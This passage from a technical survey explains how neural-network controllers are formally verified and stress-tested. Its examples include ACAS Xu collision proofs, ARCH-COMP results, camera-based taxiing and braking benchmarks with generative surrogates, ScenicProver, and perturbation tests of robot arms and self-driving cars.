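Now suppose that the real braking rate is b′, which is lower than b. By the chain rule, the braking distance v²/(2b) then shrinks at a rate of only (v/b) × b′, and

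dh/dt = −v + v·b′/b = −v(1 − b′/b).

So h falls at a rate of v(1 − b′/b), which violates the third condition, and the proof fails because its assumption about the brakes is false. On the wet road, where b is 6 and b′ is 4, a stop from 15 m/s uses up 9.4 m of margin. A car that started braking with 12 m of margin will still stop with 2.6 m to spare, even though the proof does not cover it.

A designer can allow for variation in braking by setting b to the weakest braking rate expected. If b is 4 m/s², any actual braking rate of 4 m/s² or more keeps h from decreasing.

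The proof also assumes that the controller brakes fully whenever h reaches zero. If a neural network gives the braking command, the verifier has to check its output at every point on the curve d = v²/(2b). This reduces the closed-loop problem to checking the network's output over a set of inputs, which existing tools can do for small networks.

Finding a suitable barrier function is usually the hard part. The braking formula provides one for the car, but most systems have no such formula. A failed search does not show that a system is unsafe. Engineers also use barrier functions during operation to correct commands that would take a system out of its envelope.

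### ACAS Xu: from single outputs to whole encounters

The original ACAS Xu design stored its advisories in lookup tables of more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers trained the 45 networks to reproduce an early version of the tables in about 3 MB. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, small enough for detailed analysis, and the set became a standard test for verification tools.

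Most of the early proofs concerned single outputs. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes ten standard properties, each requiring every input in a given region to produce an output in a permitted region. One requires the network to order a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks". Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how far the aircraft has turned by the time it reaches the intruder.

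Bak and Tran tried to prove that whole encounters are safe, under five assumptions that favour the system. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the intruder flies straight, and that the system's own aircraft obeys advisories immediately, keeps a constant speed while adjusting its heading once a second, and turns at exactly the ordered rate.

Real flights will often violate these assumptions, which makes a proof of safety less convincing. But a system that fails under such ideal conditions cannot be safe over a wider range that includes them, so the assumptions strengthen a counterexample.

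#### State quantization and the backward search

Bak and Tran used state quantization to avoid analysing the inside of a network. This method rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before the network runs. All states in one grid cell then produce the same input and therefore the same advisory, so a verifier can determine what the network does throughout the cell by running it once. The method works for a network of any size or design.

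They then searched backward from the collisions. They divided the unsafe states into pieces, using 4 squares for position, 11 ranges for the system's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. They further divided these by the five possible previous advisories and by whether the flight was level or the difference in altitude was changing, for a total of 1,267,200 pieces.

For each piece, the program reversed the last second of flight. The last advisory determines the turn rate, so the program could calculate exactly where the aircraft had been one second earlier. It listed the grid cells that these earlier positions touched, ran the networks on each one, and kept only the cells in which a network would have issued that advisory. It then went back another second from those cells.

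A branch of the search ends when no cells remain. If a branch reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system has not yet begun to act, the program has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. If every branch ends without reaching that distance, the quantized system is safe.

#### Collisions within a minute

The program usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. When a path led to a collision only in the quantized system, they could halve the grid spacing and search again.

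In one of the collisions, the system's own aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network ordered a right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the slow aircraft could not get out of the way in time, and 56 seconds later the two were 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this.

They were more concerned about the encounter in which the system turned an aircraft back into the path of an overtaking intruder. Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without them. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

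#### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft carrying the system to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, the program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors and found no path to a collision. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The search found a real counterexample at 964 feet per second, in which the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit.

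The proof applies only to the quantized system. The original networks receive the exact state and could give a different advisory somewhere inside a cell. A manufacturer could remove this difference by building the rounding into the aircraft's software. Bak and Tran think this could help with certification but would usually make performance slightly worse.

The program also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in half a second, so the program could miss a collision that happens between checks. The counterexamples are still valid, because in each one the aircraft are too close at the moment of a check. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

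#### Comparison with random simulation

Random simulation would have found some of these failures, but far fewer of the unusual ones. Bak and Tran simulated encounters under the same favourable assumptions, choosing the starting conditions uniformly at random. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in level flight and another 100 with changing altitude.

| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
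|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe runs per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in an unsafe simulated run | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in a reported counterexample from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When altitude changed, about seven in 150 million runs were unsafe on average. A tester who ran a single batch would have had roughly a 93% chance of seeing no unsafe runs.

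In the unsafe level-flight runs, the intruder averaged 998 feet per second and the system's own aircraft averaged 133. One sentence in the paper describes a slow intruder and a fast own aircraft, but the figures that follow it and most of the detailed counterexamples show the opposite.

These figures are not accident rates, because speeds and headings in real traffic are not uniformly random, and an unmanned aircraft may seldom meet an intruder eight times as fast as itself. The results also concern networks that reproduce an early prototype's tables, so they do not show that the tables themselves, or later versions of ACAS Xu, have the same faults.

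### Proofs under less favourable assumptions

Julian and Kochenderfer measured how far they could relax such assumptions before a proof failed. They used two simpler systems of their own, inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family. VerticalCAS issues climb and descent instructions, and HorizontalCAS issues turn instructions.

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed an intruder in level flight and let the pilot's acceleration differ from the expected value, typically 12.2 ft/s². The proof held for differences of up to 5 ft/s², or about 40%. At 5 ft/s², the calculated separation fell from 390 to 101 feet, just above the 100-foot limit. At 6 ft/s², it fell to 12 feet and the proof failed. They point out that over-approximation alone could explain such a failure, so the system may be safe with larger differences than the proof shows.

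When pilots could respond up to three seconds late, the calculation found many possible collisions. For example, the system orders a descent when an intruder is just above. If the pilot is still following an earlier order to climb, the aircraft passes above the intruder. The system may then reverse its advice, and the pilot may again be late to follow it. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that stops the system from reversing its advice more than once, and the proof succeeded.

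The safety proof for HorizontalCAS had much less tolerance for uncertainty. With exact turn rates, the aircraft provably stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but even a slight variation in turn rate made the proof fail. Retraining the networks to issue advisories more readily allowed a variation of 0.2 degrees per second but made alerts more frequent. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, the network analysis took about 100 times as long and the safety proof failed. In many cells, the networks could order either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the calculation had to allow for endless reversals.

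The analysis of the HorizontalCAS networks took 227 processor-hours, assuming no sensor error. Bak and Tran later applied their own method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two fixed speeds. They proved the quantized system safe in 61 seconds on 128 virtual processors, which is at most about two processor-hours, but their calculation did not allow for any variation in turn rate.

### What current tools can handle

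The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools that verify closed-loop systems. The latest results for neural-network controllers are in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 problems. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs, except for a version of VerticalCAS whose networks have nine outputs. Most proofs covered 1 to 20 seconds.

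| Problem | State variables | Time horizon | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, each in about 3 s or less |
| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |
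| Keeping a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

The starting sets are often narrow. In the braking problem, the two cars' initial speeds each vary by 0.2 m/s, and the car in front brakes in one prescribed way. For the pole on the cart, CORA's proof covers 40% of the range in each of the four variables, or 2.6% of the original starting set by volume.

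The last two problems also show how errors build up. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds must account for 500 decisions. In the docking problem, simulated spacecraft behaved well, but CORA's calculated reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which varies nonlinearly with the distance to the target. JuliaReach found a proof with the range of starting speeds halved in each direction.

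Small changes in the assumptions can reverse a result. Three tools proved that a network would bring a pendulum into the required range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second, using a model in which the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Immrax used a model in which the network acts continuously, and found a run that misses the range. In the VerticalCAS problem, with the aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but both found a collision for a pilot who always chooses the worst one.

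The 2026 competition reused the 2025 problems, and the returning tools solved essentially the same ones as before. They improved mainly in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on a double pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14.

### Are proofs for small systems useful?

A common objection is that these systems are too small to matter. For complete driving systems, the objection is sound. A network with 1,000 neurons and a dozen inputs is far simpler than the software that drives a car through a city, and a proof may cover only five seconds of a journey. Results barely changed from 2025 to 2026, so there is little reason to expect this to change soon.

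A partial proof can still identify a region in which a system is safe. Clavière and colleagues mapped this region for ACAS Xu. They fixed the aircraft's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, and let the intruder appear anywhere on a circle 8,000 feet away. They divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes. When the proof failed for a box, they split it into eight, up to twice. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe for encounters lasting up to 20 seconds. The share was about 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and 85% to 100% elsewhere. They suggest that a monitor could use the map to switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state.

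Some of the other 9.7% of states may be safe, and the calculation weights rare and common encounters equally, so this figure is not a collision rate. The map is useful only if the aircraft can measure its state well enough to determine which region it is in, and if the backup controller can handle that 9.7%.

The safe region also has to include the conditions in which people will use the system. Bak and Tran's proof covers only speeds of 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 km/h) and above, which is faster than an airliner normally cruises. It does not cover slow unmanned aircraft, which were involved in most of the simulated collisions.

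Designers can make proofs easier by choosing a suitable controller. One competition problem compares two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. The second was trained on sets of possible states instead of single points to make it more robust. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the robust one.

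Quantization removes the limit on network size but not on the number of state variables. With 20 grid steps per variable, a system with five variables has 3.2 million cells, and one with 12, like the quadrotor, has about 4 quadrillion. A backward search does not have to visit every cell, but it must still cover every unsafe state, and the number of pieces grows in the same way.

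## Proof for systems that perceive through cameras

A verifier can follow a range of positions and speeds through a neural network because those ranges are easy to write down. A camera-based controller takes pixels as input, and no formula gives the pixels a camera will record in each state of the world. The image depends on the vehicle's position, the light, the weather, worn paint and everything else in view. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to mathematically model the range of images a real system may encounter.

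Aircraft taxiing is a standard example. TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's sideways offset p from the centreline and its heading error θ. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a smaller network for the same task, on a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. The steering angle φ follows from the two estimates, p̂ in metres and θ̂ in degrees:

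φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂.

In each time step Δt, the aircraft then moves according to

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed and L, also 5 m, is the distance between the front and back wheels.

If the controller received p and θ directly, a verifier could cover them with a grid of cells, as in the ACAS Xu proofs. But the original camera image has 200 × 360 colour pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and even the 8 × 16 grey version that the smaller network uses has 128. Splitting each of those 128 into just two ranges would produce 2¹²⁸ boxes, about 3 × 10³⁸, and hardly any would contain a picture of a runway. Katz and colleagues point out that picking out the ones that do would require defining every image that looks like a runway. Local robustness tests avoid this problem by checking only small changes to the pixels of a given picture, but those changes do not include different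 lighting or skid marks.

Researchers get around the missing formula by limiting the network's errors, by measuring how often it makes each error, or by replacing the camera with a model.

### Perception contracts

Under an assume-guarantee contract, a component's behaviour satisfies a guarantee G whenever an assumption A holds. An engineer can combine all the components' contracts into a proof about the whole system. For a perception network, the contract limits the difference between the network's estimate and the true value, so the rest of the proof doesn't need to involve images.

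The steering law shows how much error the taxiing controller can tolerate. Suppose the network's estimates are wrong by a constant e_p metres and e_θ degrees. The aircraft settles where it neither turns nor drifts, which means that φ and θ are both zero. Substituting p + e_p and e_θ for the two estimates gives

p = −e_p − 0.59e_θ.

Errors of 2 m and 5 degrees in the same direction therefore leave the aircraft about 5 m off centre. If it starts on the centreline, errors that vary within these limits can push it only slightly further, at least for small angles and continuously updated steering. The runway extends 10 m to each side of the centreline, so a network whose errors stay within these limits will keep the aircraft on the runway.

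*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception contract as an over-approximation of the perception system. For each state, the contract allows a set of estimates that should include every estimate the network actually makes, over at least part of the environment. The closed-loop proof uses the contract to show that the system stays in an invariant set. The perception system is too complex for researchers to prove that it satisfies the contract, so they check the contract against recorded data. The closed-loop proof therefore depends on an experimental premise.

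*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the method to a landing aircraft with 6 state variables and a drone with 12 that flies through a series of gates. Its algorithm adjusts the contract using the data and the safety requirement, and produces a set of conditions under which the landing is safe. It can also find conditions, such as a low sun, under which the system may violate the requirement. Engineers can use these results to set the limits of the operational design domain.

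For simple objects, geometry can replace some of the data. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, consider a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. The equations of an ideal camera determine which pixels the object covers from any viewpoint, so in this case there is a formula from state to image. The researchers test a position-estimating network on a grid of viewpoints and extend the result to the points in between:

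error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two viewpoints that give the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image can change as the camera moves, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate can change with the image. The derivation requires a finite L₁, but none exists because the images are purely black and white, so pixels flip suddenly as the camera moves. The guarantee also excludes large changes in illumination.

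### Measuring how often each error occurs

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely an accident is if the network breaks its contract, which the contract alone does not show. The method needs only the network's outputs on a labelled set of images, so it works for networks of any size, including Boeing's full 24-layer TaxiNet.

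They divided the offset, from −8 to 8 m, into five bands and the heading error, from −35 to 35 degrees, into three. This gives 15 states, plus an error state for an aircraft outside either range. For each state s, they counted how often the network gave each estimate y and turned the counts C into probabilities:

α(s)(y) = C(s, y) / Σ C(s, y′),

where the sum runs over all possible estimates y′. Each estimate leads to a known steering command, and each command to a known next state. The probabilities of the estimates therefore determine the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, and standard software can calculate the chance that it reaches the error state.

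Watson and colleagues built separate chains for bright and dark images because TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. Among dark images of an aircraft that was centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet got both position and heading right in only 499 and reported that the aircraft was pointing to one side in 621.

Each scenario in the study lasts 20 time steps in one kind of light. When two scenarios are joined, the second starts from the distribution of states at the end of the first. The table gives the highest probability of reaching the error state over two scenarios for aircraft that are at least 90% likely to start in the stated position.

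| Lighting | Start centred and straight | Start within 4.8 m of centre | Start at far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

A single chain built from all the images gives 30.7% for a centred start, which is far too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The figures are worst cases, because the calculation assumes that the other 10% of starts are in the most harmful positions. Much of the 3.0% could therefore come from bad starting positions.

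Watson and colleagues prove that if the chance of failure in each scenario is at most ε, the chance of failure over a longer journey of k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. In bright light, with suitable starting conditions, ε can be as low as 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% over ten scenarios. When bright and dark scenarios can follow in any order, they use an ε of 0.306. The bound then reaches 97% over ten scenarios, which provides almost no assurance of safety.

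They advise readers to take the probabilities "with a grain of salt". Each position band is 3.2 m wide, and the model treats all positions within a band alike. It also draws each estimate independently, although a shadow that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next. Such errors do not cancel out, so the true risk could be higher. The large difference between bright and dark conditions is more credible than any single percentage.

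### From image generators to world models

A perception surrogate is a mathematical model that stands in for a camera and scene so that a verifier can analyse the images the system would receive. Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes in the offset, the heading error and two random numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

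Connecting the generator to the controller produces one network with four inputs instead of 128, which existing tools can analyse. Katz and colleagues proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centreline within a few seconds. They had trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images of one 200 m stretch of runway, then replaced it with a simpler network that imitates it to make the proof feasible.

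The random numbers that a GAN takes as input have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which lighting or weather a given range of them covers. A wide range makes the proof harder and includes images that no camera would record, but a narrow one may leave out real images. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore removed the random numbers in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. A world model is a network that learns to reproduce what a system would observe in its environment, and theirs generates exactly one image for each state. They trained it to be most accurate on the pixels that affect the controller's command. Across four control tasks, the calculated ranges for the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, a model with one image per state cannot represent changes in light or weather.

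*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reintroduces image variation in a form that engineers can interpret. Its world model has latent variables, which are inputs that affect the image but are not part of the vehicle's state, and each one can stand for a physical quantity. In the main example, a car braking for an obstacle, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The car's state determines the layout of the image, and the sun's height changes its appearance. A proof then covers a stated range of conditions. The model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds on one processor.

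### The braking benchmark

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which a simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32-pixel image and another sets the braking. The starting states form a grid of 10,000 cells. In the grey version of the benchmark, the paper's method left 38% of the cells undecided.

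Akinwande and colleagues combine several methods:

1. Falsification simulates 5,000 random starts in each cell. If any run ends in a confirmed collision, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
2. Forward reachability, here extended to ranges of images and distance estimates, tries to prove the other cells safe.
3. Refinement tightens these ranges and splits difficult cells into smaller ones.
4. Symbolic analysis treats several steps as one calculation, which reduces the build-up of approximation errors.
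5. Backward analysis tries to rule out collisions from the states that are still undecided.

A cell is resolved if the procedure either proves it safe or finds it unsafe.

| Version | Surrogate | Verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | GAN | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey | GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | World model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

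The new procedure resolved the whole grey version in 1,043 hours of processor time. It resolved 82% of the colour version in 550 hours, and the researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 remaining cells.

Many of these results do not depend on the camera. In the benchmark's equations, the car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when the controller does not brake, and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. By the stopping-distance formula, the car stops in time from about 3,770 cells regardless of what the networks output. About 3,300 other cells contain states from which even full braking is too late. Perception can affect the result in only the remaining 2,900 or so cells.

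Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe in the grey version, almost the same as the figure of 3,770, which suggests that this stage mainly settled cases in which the camera is irrelevant. Those 3,774 include every cell that the earlier method had proved safe. The new procedure's main achievement is therefore that it settled the 2,900 or so cells in between. The unresolved cells in the colour version probably all belong to this group, which would leave about 60% of it unresolved.

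The colour result also uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. The original network relies on attention, which verifiers handle poorly. In about ten hours of processor time, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the simpler network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the attention network.

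### Does the proof apply to the real camera?

All of these proofs concern the surrogate. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state a condition under which such a proof would also hold for the camera. For every state s and every real environment ω, there must be a latent input z such that

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε,

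where h gives the camera's image and g the surrogate's. In other words, every real image must lie within a distance ε of one that the surrogate can produce for the same state. The verifier then widens each generated image by ε in every direction. If the proof still succeeds, it covers the real images too, as long as the equations of motion are also correct.

Ma and colleagues assume this condition holds and do not measure ε. Because the condition covers every possible environment, testing on a finite set of images can disprove it but cannot prove it. They trained their generator for a physical model car on simulated images, then adjusted it with 400 real ones.

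Katz and colleagues proposed a measurement that closely matches the condition. For each training image, they calculate the distance to the nearest image the generator can produce. These distances measure how well the generator covers the stretch of runway it was trained on, but not how it would perform elsewhere.

Akinwande and colleagues instead compared surrogates on simulated images held out from their world models' training. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for taxiing was 0.032 for their largest world model and 0.041 for the GAN used in the earlier proof. For the colour braking images, the typical error was 0.118 for the world model and 0.191 for a GAN. On a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the braking world model scored 0.823 and the GAN scored 0.489. The braking comparison somewhat favours the world model, because it was given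 the true height of the sun for each image and the GAN was not.

These averages do not establish that Ma and colleagues' condition holds, because it concerns the worst image. An error of 0.118 is 12% of the full brightness range, and a verifier that allowed for that much error in every image would probably prove very little. Pixel errors also matter more on the obstacle than in the sky. Akinwande and colleagues compared the network's distance estimates from real and generated frames, but they report only the median and the middle half of the results, which leaves out the extreme errors most likely to cause a crash.

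All the colour braking images came from one simulated town, and the height of the sun was the only condition deliberately varied. The proof therefore does not cover rain, fog or a dirty lens. The researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to a camera. The fully resolved grey version is even less realistic, because it uses the older GAN, which had the lowest structural similarity of the surrogates tested (0.449). The verifier also limited that GAN's four random inputs to between −0.01 and 0.01, which probably allows little variation between images.

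Two other approaches rely less on a learned image generator. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on every image a camera could record from a continuous range of positions in a detailed three-dimensional scene. The scene must still match the real place. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) uses simulator images directly to estimate which starting states lead to failure, but this estimate is not a proof.

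Unsafe results from a surrogate are easier to use than safe ones because an engineer can test a predicted collision in a simulator or on a test track. A proof of safety has no such simple check, since a single real image outside the surrogate's range may invalidate it. Engineers would also have to validate the surrogate again for each new runway or town.

### Combining proofs and tests

A proof can be useful even if it does not cover the camera in every situation. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that builds a safety argument from the contracts of separate components. The evidence for each contract can be a formal proof, a set of simulated tests or a stated assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. The formal proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

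The tool also calculates the combined uncertainty. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, assuming that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

One example from Vin and colleagues is a car with three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The car uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both within, say, 1 m of the true distance, the median must be too, however wrong the camera is. This proof covers 35% of the simulated situations, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%.

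Eight hours of simulation showed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59% with the sensor guarantees, compared with 91.55% without them, both at 99.8% confidence. Fifteen minutes of testing with the guarantees gave a stronger result than eight hours without them. One percentage point of the remaining 5.41 comes from the assumption that the brakes perform as specified at least 99% of the time. A developer who later replaces one component has to renew only the evidence that depends on it.

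The simulated camera in the example returns the true distance with a little random noise, not an image. This noise is much easier to handle than TaxiNet's persistent errors in the dark. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. A developer could replace the simple sensor model with a real perception network and a realistic simulator, but testing would then take longer and the guaranteed probability might fall.

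The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind, using satellite positioning and a camera-based position estimate. The sensors' specified conditions held in 53% of the simulated situations, and the guaranteed probability after eight hours rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. Vin and colleagues spent considerable time writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand, but the AI programming tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and uses Lean to check each proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot cause a false statement to be accepted.

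## Simulated tests that perturb the system and search for failures

Most machines that use AI are too complex for the proofs described so far, so engineers test them in simulation instead. They either change one condition by a set amount and measure how far performance falls, or use a program to search for conditions that make the machine fail.

### Robot arms under controlled perturbations

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. The best ones complete more than 95% of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) altered one condition at a time to measure how much of this success remains when conditions change. It tested ten models, four of them versions of OpenVLA. The ten averaged 91% on the original tasks,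 and one of the OpenVLA versions, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 97%.

The table shows their success on the altered tasks. It also includes a newer method, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), that describes each movement relative to what the robot currently observes instead of in fixed room coordinates.

| Condition changed | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 28% | 60% | 70% |
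| Starting pose of the arm | 31% | 37% | 66% |
| Image noise | 51% | 77% | 84% |
| Layout of objects | 61% | 77% | 82% |
| Light | 61% | 86% | 98% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65% | 82% | 80% |
| Background | 68% | 92% | 93% |

Changing the camera viewpoint or the arm's starting pose lowered performance the most. Both changes alter how the camera images relate to the movement the arm needs to make. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, which the viewpoint test does not move. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 17% of the viewpoint tests.

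Rewording the instructions had only a modest effect, apparently because the models largely ignored them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success on one of the four groups of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to carry out the original task. Because a system that ignores an input also appears robust to changes in it, a perturbation test needs some changes that should alter the system's behaviour as well as changes that should not.

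Newer models still do worse on altered tasks than on the original ones, but the gap has narrowed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 96.8% of the original tasks and 80.0% of the 10,030 altered ones, with no training on the alterations.

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the list to 22 perturbations, including errors in the arm's own position readings and delays in its commands. They ran seven models on 40 tasks, with three strengths of each perturbation and five random seeds. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. On average, the models kept 33% of their original success rate when a patch hid 10–40% of the image, 39% when the gripper's reported position was typically wrong by 1–5 cm, and 48% when commands took effect one to five steps late. Extra objects in the scene reduced success the least.

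These averages hide some near-total failures. Adding one distracting clause to the instruction left two models with less than 2% of their original success rate, while the other five kept 60% to 73%.

Some of the measured loss may not come from the perturbations. One model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% of its original success under slight motion blur and about the same under blur three times as wide. If blur were the cause, more blur should have done more harm. With delay, every model did worse as the delay grew, as expected, and at five steps the models kept only 16% to 45% of their original success.

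### Driving under weather, sensor faults and delay

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) altered the sensor data of a real car while it drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. The study tested two driving systems. One steered directly from camera images with a single neural network, and the other detected obstacles with laser scanners and planned a path around them. The researchers prepared 72 perturbations, such as artificial fog, blur and missing laser points, but left out those that took too long to compute in a moving car.

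They also applied the perturbations to recorded data, and the results often differed from those in driving. Heavy image compression changed the camera network's steering only moderately on recordings, yet the car failed at the three highest of five settings. Artificial raindrops caused more than twice the average squared error on recordings, but the car still finished the route at the highest setting. With the laser system, one kind of noise left 96% of obstacle detections intact, but the car failed at every setting. Randomly removing laser points left only 74% intact, and the car finished. During real drives, the system briefly stopped detecting parked cars, which may explain why a small average loss of detections could cause a collision.

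For the camera system, the correlation between error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56. Each setting had only about one drive, so a single surprising result could be due to chance. The overall pattern agrees with the simulated comparisons of component and system-level tests.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the camera network on perturbed images and drove the car in real conditions: on a wet road, with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, and in low sun. The original network completed one of 12 drives and the retrained one completed all 12. This is strong evidence that the retraining helped, but only on the 450 m street where the researchers had also collected the training data.

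Only closed-loop tests show the effect of delay. *SWIFT* (2026) reports driving scores on the Bench2Drive benchmark of 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds (ms) between image and command, 50.2 with 500 ms and 11.3 with 1,000 ms. The system made each new decision only after the last command took effect, so longer delays also meant fewer decisions. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a much lower limit for a different set of networks, which completed 92% to 100% of routes with an added delay of up to 100 ms but at most about 8% with 200 ms.

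An extra 100 ms adds only 1.5 m to the stopping distance at 15 m/s, so late braking alone is unlikely to explain such a steep fall. Steering is a more likely cause. If each correction responds to where the car was a moment ago, the car can overshoot, correct too late again and swing further each time.

### Finding the point at which behaviour changes

Testing at two or three settings can show that performance falls, but not at what point. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) therefore varied one measured quantity in small steps in the CARLA driving simulator. In one series of tests, the gap between two parked cars narrows from 3.64 m to zero over 12 steps. The simulated car is 1.84 m wide, and the researchers counted any gap below 2.30 m as blocked. At each width, they recorded how often the car tried to pass and how often it passed without touching anything.

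The driving system TFv6 mostly stopped attempting to pass when the gap narrowed to about 2.8 m, which was also the narrowest gap it could reliably pass. Another system, SimLingo, drove on at every width, even when the road was completely closed, but passed cleanly only when the gap was wider than about 3.4 m. SimLingo still had the highest average driving score on the blocked widths, 52.2 compared with 38 to 41 for the systems that always stopped, because the score also rewards progress.

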